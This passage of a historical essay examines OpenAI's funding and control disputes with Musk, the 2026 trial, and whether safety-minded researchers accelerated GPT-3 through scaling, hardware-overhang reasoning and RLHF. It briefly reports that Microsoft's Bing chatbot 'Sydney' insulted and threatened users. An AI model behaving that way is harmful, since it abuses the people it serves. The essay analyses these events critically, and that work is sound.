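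A month later Sutskever sent a more detailed plan, which OpenAI published in 2024 with redactions. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million to run it for a year. OpenAI's donors could have paid for that, but Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially every year and thought AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware in total. He also wanted OpenAI to have the best results in the field every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from a startup called Cerebras. He wrote that if the money came, OpenAI would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

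Sutskever's plan is the strongest evidence that OpenAI needed outside capital for compute, because he wrote it privately, long before any lawsuit, and his technical reasons turned out to be broadly right. But most of the cost came from the decision to lead the field. A lab that studied the safety of other people's systems, or published good research a year behind Google, could have managed with far less money.

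The founders now began to discuss a for-profit company. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and he called this another possible reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018, and later become a government project, at a date he marked with two question marks. The last step suggests that he didn't see the company only as a way to get rich, although such plans are easy to make when AGI seems far away.

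On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

### The negotiations over control

The negotiations took about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported on 28 August that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million at the start, because the data centre alone would cost that much. She thought that between $200 million and $1 billion would satisfy them. They would not accept an arrangement that gave any one person absolute control of AGI. (Zilis was never a neutral witness. She is an executive at Musk's companies and the mother of four of his children, as Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, reported.)

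Musk seemed to insist on owning between 50% and 60% of the company. On 13 September he emailed Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people, and that he wanted at least 25% of the influence. In its published timeline, OpenAI leaves out this qualification and says that he demanded "absolute control". A public benefit corporation registered by Musk's wealth manager came into existence two days later, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk was therefore willing to run OpenAI as a for-profit company in 2017, if he controlled it at first.

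Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe that Musk's control would fade. In their 20 September email warning against an AGI dictatorship, they reminded him that he had said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. They offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that was what it took to work with him. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that they could start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would provide no funding until they had committed to stay.

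The talks with Musk broke down over who would control the company, although everyone involved agreed that it needed a great deal of money. Both sides cared enough about control to give up resources for it. Musk was the richest backer available, so the founders would presumably have accepted his terms if they had cared only about compute. Musk could have funded a lab without running it if all he wanted was for a responsible one to keep up with Google.

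Afterwards the founders disagreed about how much they could raise from donors. According to Altman's summary, which Zilis passed on two days later, Brockman and Sutskever thought that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman was sure only of tens of millions. Altman also said that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was unhappy about the move towards a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. At this stage, one of the main safety-motivated funders was giving OpenAI a reason to avoid commercial investors, but it could offer perhaps a hundredth of what Sutskever thought AGI would cost.

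### Brockman's journal

Brockman's private notes from these months are the best evidence that personal wealth affected the decisions. He asked himself what would take him to $1 billion and, according to the newsletter essay *A Billion-Dollar Myth*, wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". In another passage, he considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk and predicted that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

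How bad Brockman's question about $1 billion looks depends on when he asked it. Atkins (2026), reporting for Law360, put it just days after he had told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If so, he was reassuring a donor while planning to get rich. But in the lines the judge quoted before the trial, he also considered what he would lose by accepting Musk's terms, which suggests that Musk's offer was still open. In that case he was comparing two possible deals, as most people would. The passage about not being honest with Musk is damaging whichever date is right, because Brockman admits in it that Musk would have a fair complaint.

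Equity had made Brockman care about the financial outcome before any investor bought shares. He may also have wanted AGI to go well, but his notes make it hard to believe that the founders adopted a for-profit structure only because compute was expensive.

### Tokens, Tesla and Musk's exit

In January 2018 Altman was exploring an initial coin offering, which would have raised money for OpenAI by selling digital tokens. He told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects, and that he would consult the whole staff. Ten days later Musk refused to support the idea, saying it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman replied that the team's thinking had moved the same way. The safety staff could at least object to a way of raising money, though Musk's refusal alone might have ended it.

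On 31 January Karpathy sent Musk a count of submissions to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy then argued that OpenAI couldn't raise money on Google's scale, and that publishing its research might make things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it with more compute. He thought turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would attract investment, but building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and investors might push the lab in the wrong directions. He most wanted Tesla to fund OpenAI with its profits from self-driving cars, and Musk called this "exactly right".

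Karpathy's argument about compute was reasonable, but he and Musk stood to benefit, since Tesla would have gained control of OpenAI's researchers. The other founders refused, and Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI wrote in its first public account of the dispute that he had withheld funding during the 2017 talks and that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had covered salaries and operations. The founders' effort to keep one man from controlling OpenAI lost it its most prominent donor and made it more likely to depend on a corporate investor.

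Brockman had answered Musk's warning with a three-year plan for a much larger OpenAI. He wrote that the lab's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that it alone was on a path to solving safety "at least in broad strokes" within those three years. No lab had done so by 2021. A founder who believes such a forecast will think the world is safer if his lab wins, which makes it easy to justify raising money.

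### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 Altman was planning an investment with returns capped at 50 times the sum invested. Zilis wrote that four or five large companies were interested and seemed willing "just for access reasons". So before Microsoft's investment, Altman was already telling people that large companies would accept limited profits in exchange for early use of the technology.

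In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". He was also arranging to move its computing to Microsoft from Google, the competitor OpenAI was founded to oppose. Musk replied nine days later that, without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough because OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

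In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. In it, OpenAI explained that exponential growth in spending on compute had forced it to scale much faster than planned. It had been unable to raise enough as a nonprofit, and expected to need "many billions of dollars". Investors' returns would be capped at 100 times their investment, twice the limit Altman had mentioned a year earlier. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake, and members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values if that would prevent a race in which safety suffered.

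These terms would not have appealed to a founder who wanted as much money as possible, or to an investor who wanted ordinary control. But a cap of 100 times gave up little. It would have allowed Microsoft $100 billion of profit on its $1 billion, and OpenAI would have had to become one of the most valuable companies in the world before the nonprofit gained anything from the limit. The voting rules were a more serious safeguard, if the board could use them against a backer that supplied nearly all the lab's compute. In the email containing the draft, Altman told Musk that he was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

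Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its cloud provider, later building the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. Microsoft's motive is clearest in an email released in the US government's antitrust suit against Google. In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates that he had become very worried about Google's lead in AI, and that Microsoft was years behind in the scale of its machine learning. The email was private, embarrassing to Scott, and written a month before the deal, so it deserves more weight than any press release. Microsoft was protecting an existing business against Google. OpenAI's founders had also set out to oppose Google, though mostly for different reasons, and the deal served both companies.

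### What the 2026 trial settled

At the trial, Brockman agreed under oath, when questioned by Musk's lawyer, that he held a stake worth about $30 billion and had invested nothing himself, as Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026) reported. He also admitted that he never gave the $100,000 he had pledged in 2015 to help attract other donors. He insisted that OpenAI had kept to its mission and had created "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", with equity worth over $150 billion.

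That answer is relevant to whether the nonprofit was better off, but it doesn't show what Brockman wanted in 2017, because a founder could enrich himself and a charity with the same decision. The nonprofit's wealth also doesn't measure how safely OpenAI developed AI, or whether AGI would benefit humanity, which was the mission.

Musk's motives also looked mixed. Brockman testified that Musk wanted control partly because he had lacked it at an earlier company and disliked that, and that he linked control to a plan for an $80 billion city on Mars. Mint described a joke trophy that OpenAI staff gave to an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. Dario Amodei, then a safety team lead and later a co-founder of Anthropic, helped award it. Gold and Delouya mention texts in which Musk and Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. If Musk's only aim had been to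 stop big technology companies from owning AGI, he would probably not have considered Zuckerberg as a partner.

The jury did not rule on any of this, because all nine jurors found that Musk had filed his two surviving claims too late. Those claims were that OpenAI and its founders had breached a charitable trust and had unjustly enriched themselves. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the limits as three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk refiled his suit in August 2024, so the harm had to date from after August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He argued that he had only understood the full change at OpenAI in 2023, but the jurors concluded that he had known enough by 2021.

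The jury's verdict was advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding on timing. The jurors did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk had acted improperly by hiring away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Even a verdict on the merits would have settled less about motive than people expected, because whether someone breached a charitable trust does not show whether they acted out of greed or good intentions.

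Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge expected the appeal to be difficult. The appeal that International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described as under way that summer was in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

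### Compute, control and personal gain

The documents behind this history differ a good deal in how far one can trust them on motive.

| Document | Intended reader | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman's journal, 2017 | Himself | Lawyers chose which lines to quote |
| Sutskever's hardware plan, July 2017 | Musk and Brockman | He was asking a donor for money |
| Zilis's notes, 2017–2018 | Musk | She summarised other people's views |
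| Microsoft's draft terms, 2016 | OpenAI | A negotiating document |
| Scott's email, June 2019 | Microsoft's leaders | He was arguing for a deal |
| Draft announcement, March 2019 | The public | OpenAI wanted staff and investors |
| OpenAI's timeline, December 2024 | The public, during the lawsuit | One party selected the emails |
| Musk's and Brockman's testimony, 2026 | Judge and jury | Both had billions at stake |

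OpenAI's later account agrees fairly well with the private papers on compute. In its timeline, OpenAI says it realized in "early 2017" that it would need billions, while the emails it offers as proof are from June and July, but that is a small discrepancy. The need for compute was real, and the founders discussed it with each other before they had any reason to defend themselves in court. The private papers also show a struggle over control and an interest in personal wealth, two motives that the 2019 announcement mostly left out.

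Personal gain explains OpenAI's founding least well. Several early researchers accepted much lower pay than Google or Facebook would have given them, and Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no equity in OpenAI and never had. Personal gain explains more from 2017 onwards, when Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over shares. Even then, it can't fully explain either man's choices, because they rejected the largest offer they had, and Musk twice invited them to start their own company. Equity probably made the for-profit structure more attractive to them and later made it very hard to reverse.

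Concern about control explains why they chose one backer over another. Microsoft asked for less formal power than Musk did, and the capped-profit structure let the founders take its money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The board had less control in practice than the structure formally gave it. An expert witness testified that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's value had become larger than the nonprofit's. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he and Microsoft's executives exchanged messages about who should sit on a new board, and Scott rejected one candidate outright.

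Concern about safety is harder to separate from the other motives. It appears in the plans for bylaws, in the staff's objections to selling tokens and in the promise to merge with a more careful rival, but nobody in the messages from these years chose a smaller computer because a bigger one would be dangerous. Where it affected OpenAI's pace, it mostly supported the belief that the right people had to build AGI first. In April 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's rapid progress at Dota was making its staff worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. OpenAI continued to raise money for larger experiments.

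OpenAI's leaders decided in the summer of 2017 that they needed enormous amounts of compute, then spent two years looking for someone to pay for it. The money therefore can't have given them the idea, which counts against the simplest version of the funding thesis. But Google had already bought far more hardware without a comparable safety mission or any prompting from OpenAI. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, more than 160 times as many as OpenAI's 600. OpenAI's founders had less hardware, but they were strongly convinced that a lab should put as much of its compute as possible into a few very large experiments.

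## Did safety concern make GPT-3 bigger and earlier?

OpenAI acted on that conviction with GPT-3, the language model it announced in May 2020. Several of the researchers who worked on it were concerned about safety and later founded Anthropic. GPT-3 is the most likely case of a frontier system arriving early because of concern about safety.

### Ten thousand chips for one model

The fullest account of the decision is in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. Her account begins with a safety project. In 2017, one of Dario Amodei's teams taught a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of two attempts they preferred. Amodei wanted to try the method on a more realistic task. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Alec Radford had built OpenAI's first GPT model, but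 it was too weak. Radford collected a bigger dataset while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2.

By then Amodei thought that scaling up language models might be the fastest path to AGI. OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a bigger model might be more dangerous. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible anyway and hold back the release, because a longer lead over other labs would give its researchers time to make the model safe. Altman agreed.

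Microsoft was about to deliver a machine with ten thousand V100s, Nvidia's best chips for training neural networks at the time. Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model, according to a passage from Hao quoted in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Most researchers then considered a few dozen chips a large training run. Some of Amodei's colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others argued that smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and three of OpenAI's leaders backed him. Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

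In Hao's account, only Amodei had a safety reason for the run. The account is therefore much stronger evidence that someone worried about safety proposed the run than that OpenAI approved it out of worry. Hao also relied heavily on what people told her afterwards, which is weak evidence of motive. Amodei's remark about human values is better evidence because he made it before GPT-3 existed, when he had no decision to defend.

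The same researchers' work helped bring in the money. Bill Gates was the last Microsoft leader to oppose investing in OpenAI, and neither OpenAI's Dota program nor its robotic hand had changed his mind. He wanted a model that could read books and help with research. In April 2019 a small group from OpenAI showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and his opposition softened enough for the deal to go ahead. So a project that began partly as safety research helped OpenAI get the commercial investment that paid for the machine used to train GPT-3.

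### Who wrote the papers

The published papers confirm that future founders of Anthropic were central to the work. Four of the ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper of January 2020 later co-founded Anthropic, as did six of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper.

| Later Anthropic founder | Scaling-law paper | GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Gave guidance throughout | Designed and led the research |
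| Jared Kaplan | Led the research jointly | Predicted that a giant model would keep improving |
| Sam McCandlish | Led the research jointly | Made the same prediction with Kaplan |
| Tom Brown | Helped to write the transformer code | One of four lead authors |
| Benjamin Mann | – | One of four lead authors |
| Jack Clark | – | Co-author |

We can't infer from authorship why anyone did the work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives practical and scientific reasons in its introduction. Existing models needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, whereas people usually need only a short instruction or a few demonstrations. The researchers expected a much larger model to be better at learning a task from examples in its prompt, and they were right. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples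 and 71.2% with several. A technical paper would probably leave out an argument about beating careless rivals, so its absence means little.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier transformer that Brown and colleagues list. The earlier models on their list had grown from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. The team also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 for comparison, the largest with 13 billion parameters. It could have taken a smaller step by stopping at that size for a while, and it would still have had one of the largest language models in the world.

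### "Someone else would do it anyway"

OpenAI's researchers had three safety reasons for scaling, and the most familiar was that another company would soon build the same thing. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, later said a common view there was that advances in hardware and other labs' research largely determined when risky AI would arrive. If so, OpenAI could affect who built it but had little influence over when.

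The sizes of earlier models give some support to the view that a model as large as GPT-3 would have come soon even without safety concern. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which had no special fear of AI, built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. In the year after GPT-2, the size of the largest model grew about elevenfold. At that pace, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters in early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did.

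But growth in model size is easy to sustain while it is cheap, and the next tenfold increase required a supercomputer. Safety researchers had also helped build GPT-2, which helped start the trend. Hao concluded that no other company put unlimited money into scaling until ChatGPT came out, and Google's leaders were among those who held back. Her conclusion is about enormous sums, though, and a company could have trained a model the size of GPT-3 for far less.

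The argument for going first also has a problem, because a longer lead means more acceleration. Going first gave OpenAI only a short lead if a competitor was about to build the same model, but it brought the technology forward by years if no competitor was close. The argument therefore works best when the lead is long enough to be useful but the acceleration is small enough to accept. It also depends on what the lab does with its lead.

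OpenAI gave away much of its lead. Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws and predicted that "larger language models will perform better". In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers, reportedly sooner than Amodei wanted. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, had also moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models.

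henryaj compares this with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept his findings from other scientists and urged his colleagues to do likewise. He pressed the American government to build the bomb only after it appeared that Germany was building one. In 2019, by contrast, it wasn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars on training a language model. The comparison is a little hard on OpenAI, since other companies were already publishing larger models. But it is fair about secrecy. A team that wanted a lead in order to work on safety had every reason to keep the scaling laws to itself.

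### Did alignment research need a giant model?

The second reason for scaling was that researchers needed very capable models to study alignment properly, meaning the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Amodei's wish for a model that could discuss human values is an early version of this argument. Altman repeated the argument in February 2023, when he wrote that OpenAI's "best safety work has come from working with our most capable models".

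Christiano's experience supports this up to a point. In Christiano (2023), a defence of his years at OpenAI, he recalled that he and Radford tried to train a language model from human feedback in mid-2017, using an older kind of network. The results were too poor to justify expanding the work. Irving's team did not get the method to work on language until 2019, while OpenAI was building GPT-2. A researcher who had refused to work with larger models would have learned very little about the method in those years.

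GPT-3 was too weak for the more ambitious experiments Christiano wanted to run next. These involved debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and decomposition, in which they split a hard question into parts that a person can check. In the discussion below his essay, he wrote that he had expected interesting results from one of the smaller GPT-3 models and was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". He said most of the follow-up work started to succeed only with later models. He thought the best argument that his work had not mattered was that he could have waited for others to develop the basic method and meanwhile studied approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

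This weakens the second reason. It confirms that some safety research needs very capable models, but the researchers' guess at how capable was off by a factor of about a hundred. The same argument would have justified the next model, and the one after that. It also doesn't explain why they needed the most capable model in the world. They needed one good enough for their experiments, and a lab that built the same model two years later could have run those experiments with two more years to prepare.

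### The hardware overhang

The third reason is the least intuitive, because it treats speed now as a way of getting slower progress later. It goes like this:

1. Chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not AI labs use them.
2. If labs hold back, the gap grows between the compute they use and the compute they could use. This gap is the hardware overhang.
3. Sooner or later somebody notices how well large models work and closes the gap quickly, by spending far more money on chips that already exist.
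4. AI then improves in a sudden jump, which leaves people little time to find out what goes wrong, write rules or adapt.
5. If labs use the hardware as it becomes available, powerful AI comes sooner, but each later improvement has to wait for new chips or more money.

Suppose the richest company in the world can spend $100 billion on a training run, a figure invented for illustration. If the first AI system powerful enough to transform the economy costs $10 billion to train, the company can immediately afford a run ten times larger. If everyone waits until chips are ten times cheaper, the first such system costs $1 billion, and the company can immediately afford a run a hundred times larger. Christiano used the same two prices and thought the $10 billion world was significantly better.

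Step 1 is the weak point of the overhang argument. When labs buy more chips, chipmaking becomes more profitable and manufacturers build more factories, so more hardware is available later than there would have been otherwise. This effect was probably small in 2019, since ten thousand chips would hardly have changed Nvidia's plans, but it was clearly large by the mid-2020s. The argument was therefore stronger when OpenAI was planning GPT-3 than it has been since.

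Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly about five years earlier. But slower progress would also have given the safety community more time to grow, and he counted the loss of that time among the harms of acceleration that outweighed this benefit. He concluded that the argument had been wrong even before GPT-3, and that "motivated cognition" had probably helped make it popular at OpenAI. He thought selection was a more realistic explanation, meaning that people who found such arguments convincing were more likely to work there and be heard.

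He guessed that a year of acceleration lowered humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, and that critics of OpenAI exaggerated how much it had sped up AI development. He also said that many safety-minded employees had opposed decisions that accelerated AI, so their concern sometimes pushed OpenAI to slow down.

Christiano was uncertain about speed before he worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), notes of a conversation from May 2015, records his view that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but that other considerations offset this risk, including that AI might help with other threats to humanity's existence. He was then a student with no lab to defend, so he can't have invented the uncertainty to excuse OpenAI. His view shows that people could sincerely fear AI and still not regard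 speeding it up as clearly bad.

### Altman's plans for more chips

Altman made the overhang argument publicly in a February 2023 post on OpenAI's plans for AGI. He wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slow takeoff (a gradual transition from human-level AI to superintelligence) "due to less of a compute overhang". A year later, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips.

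The journalist Lovely pointed out in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the two positions are hard to reconcile. If AGI is safer when compute is scarce, a company that wants safe AGI should not try to make compute plentiful. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's global spending on semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

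Lovely reported no answer from Altman, but a defender could argue that a chip that goes straight from the factory into a training run never sits unused, so a lab could build factories and still avoid an overhang if it used everything they made. This answers only part of the objection, because chips in use can also be dangerous. A lab that reaches human-level AI can move chips from serving customers to research within days, and with more chips in the world it could make a larger jump in capabilities.

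Altman's later case for expansion was about national power. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he told the US Senate in 2025, and he presented the $500 billion Stargate data centre project as a way to keep the United States in the lead. This is concern about who controls AI, and it is a reason to build as much hardware as possible. The overhang argument probably never had much influence on what Altman did, though he could have changed his mind within a year. We can infer little from this about Amodei, whose recorded reasons in 2019 were OpenAI's lead and the needs of alignment research.

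### Human feedback as safety work and as a product

The backflip project also gave OpenAI a method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that later made its models much easier to sell. In RLHF, people choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences and then scores new answers. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

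Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others introduced this version of the method in 2017. It needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the system did, which made it practical to use. Christiano saw it as a first step. He wanted to find out where simple human feedback fails, then build debate and other more elaborate methods on top of it.

Before RLHF, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce more questions. RLHF makes it far more likely to answer and less likely to be abusive. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months, a record for a consumer application, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

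One critic of Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, and credited most of that effect to RLHF. The critic said Anthropic was the only other capability-focused lab that had set up the same kind of training, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that people were excited about ChatGPT because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have been nearly as successful by training the model to imitate well-written conversations, and that if he hadn't developed RLHF, somebody else would have done so once it was worth money.

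The two sides agreed more than they first appeared to. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2–5%. Christiano accepted that as plausible and estimated that it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that the ChatGPT release as a whole might account for one to four. The critic's figure was 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money went to companies that were trying to build AGI, and partly because it drew Google and Microsoft into a race. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI, including his part in training early language models, brought AGI forward by a few days in total. All of these figures are guesses by people who had argued about the matter for years.

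In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, which sometimes insulted and threatened its users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and argued in the discussion of Christiano's essay that its behaviour showed the difference between a product that could make money and one that couldn't. Another participant thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence. Still, a large company cares a great deal about its chatbot's worst behaviour, and RLHF probably helps more with that than with average answers.

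Another objection was that RLHF research did no good if others would have done it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot", for good or ill, and that the question is how large the benefits and harms are. He was right, but his answer also counts against the first reason for building GPT-3, because if timing matters that much, a lab can't excuse training a model by saying that somebody else would have trained it later.

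Christiano largely accepted this. He wrote that the main argument that safety-minded people had done harm was based on their role in training language models, not on RLHF. His concession is more believable because he had an incentive to defend his old colleagues.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

A 2025 essay that circulated on AI safety forums used these points to accuse the future founders and advisers of Anthropic of having been, in effect, "moderate accelerationists" from the start. According to the essay, they had increased the compute behind OpenAI's language models 10,000-fold in about three years, published the method, and given flawed safety reasons for both. Its rough guess was that a product like ChatGPT had arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed, and it blamed Amodei's circle for removing most of the obstacles.

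The essay's writer called it a one-sided case and acknowledged that Sutskever officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's language models, and that Radford, who led the work with Amodei, had never publicly committed himself to safety. The essay also relies very heavily on Hao.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee claimed to have non-public information and said they would have quit years ago if the essay were right. But they didn't have time to respond in detail and named no specific error about GPT-3. Their complaint about Hao concerned her reporting on Anthropic, while it was OpenAI that decided to use ten thousand chips, before the employee joined Anthropic. An employee also has obvious reasons to defend the company. The reply is a reason to be careful with Hao's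 account of people's characters and private motives, but it does little to undermine her account of who argued for the run. The credits in the GPT-3 paper support her account of Amodei's role.

Another reader accepted that safety-minded people had worked on capability and argued that this was good, because if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the main result is that less worried people build it, and the delay is a minor side effect. This reader defended the researchers' judgement without denying that they had sped things up.

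### The same team without the worry

If Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown had been just as talented but had cared only about making AI more capable, they would still have wanted to train GPT-3. Their scaling laws predicted that a giant model would keep improving, Microsoft was supplying the machine, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman already had reasons to approve it.

It is less clear that anyone would have proposed GPT-3 at that size in 2019 without a concern for safety. Sutskever is the obvious candidate, since he had wanted an overwhelming hardware advantage since 2017. The underlying ideas didn't come from safety research. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and Radford developed the GPT method for reasons unrelated to alignment. But OpenAI was also spending its compute on video games and robotics, and many of its staff didn't believe in language models until GPT-2. Amodei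 had an unusual reason to favour language, because people can discuss values with a language model but not with a robotic hand. He also had a reason to hurry, because his plan depended on being well ahead of other labs. A team interested only in capability would have had less reason to overrule colleagues who wanted to take smaller steps.

Without their concern about safety, some of these people might not have worked at OpenAI. A talented researcher who cared only about capability could have earned more at Google, which also had far more chips, although Google's leaders would have had to approve a training run on the scale of GPT-3's.

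Safety concern most likely affected the size of the jump and its date, perhaps by a year or so, more than it affected whether companies would build large language models. Hao alone would be weak evidence for this, but Microsoft provides a rough comparison. It built the machine and was already worried about Google's lead, yet its own largest language model, announced in February 2020, was only about a tenth the size of GPT-3.

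## Did companies without a safety mission face a dilemma about compute?

Google, like Microsoft, was rich but held back. The funding thesis depends on its second premise, that an organisation with no safety concern buys all the compute it can pay for without hesitating, and Google is the obvious place to test it. Between 2017 and 2022 Google had its own AI chips, a hugely profitable business and the transformer, which its researchers had invented. It isn't a perfectly clean case, because it also owned DeepMind, whose founders worried about catastrophe. But Google's leaders have given other reasons for their decisions in those years.

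### Google before ChatGPT

In the early years of Google Brain, researchers had to do little more than ask for computing power. Oriol Vinyals recalled in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that when his project ran out of processors, his colleague Jeff Dean would change a number on an internal website and double its capacity. This easy access didn't last, but Google kept buying chips. In 2017, Sutskever guessed that Google Brain had 100,000 GPUs. But Google spread its chips across many projects. OpenAI produced GPT-3 because it put a whole supercomputer into one language model before Google did anything similar.

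The price can't explain this. In 2020, outsiders guessed that a training run of GPT-3's size would cost between $5 million and $15 million. In 2022, Google's parent company, Alphabet, averaged more than $15 million in revenue every half hour.

In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after it published the transformer paper in 2017. He said Google hadn't taken the paper very seriously or put enough into scaling up compute, and had been too scared to show chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. His account is weak evidence because he was recalling events eight years later. It is somewhat more believable because he was admitting a failure, although that became easier once Google had caught up.

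Gwern, an outsider, had made a similar diagnosis in 2020. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea with no product attached, while DeepMind's Hassabis expected AGI to require rebuilding something like the human brain, one module at a time. In his view, DeepMind could be patient because its funding from Google was secure. OpenAI lacked that security and would have lost if it had copied DeepMind's approach, so it bet on scale. If Gwern was right, secure funding made DeepMind *less* inclined to gamble on one enormous model, which is nearly the opposite of what the funding thesis predicts.

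After GPT-3 came out, both parts of Google changed course fairly quickly. DeepMind published Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. Google Brain followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and took about eight times the compute of GPT-3. So GPT-3, rather than ChatGPT, prompted Google's researchers to train at frontier scale, and they were doing so more than half a year before ChatGPT appeared.

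Google was still dividing its chips between two labs that competed with each other. Dean worked on PaLM and its successor at Google Brain while Vinyals led similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to split people and compute this way. The joint project, Gemini, began in early 2023. A company can evidently own an enormous amount of compute and still fail to put enough of it in one place, and more funding would not have fixed that problem at Google.

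### The chatbot that Google wouldn't release

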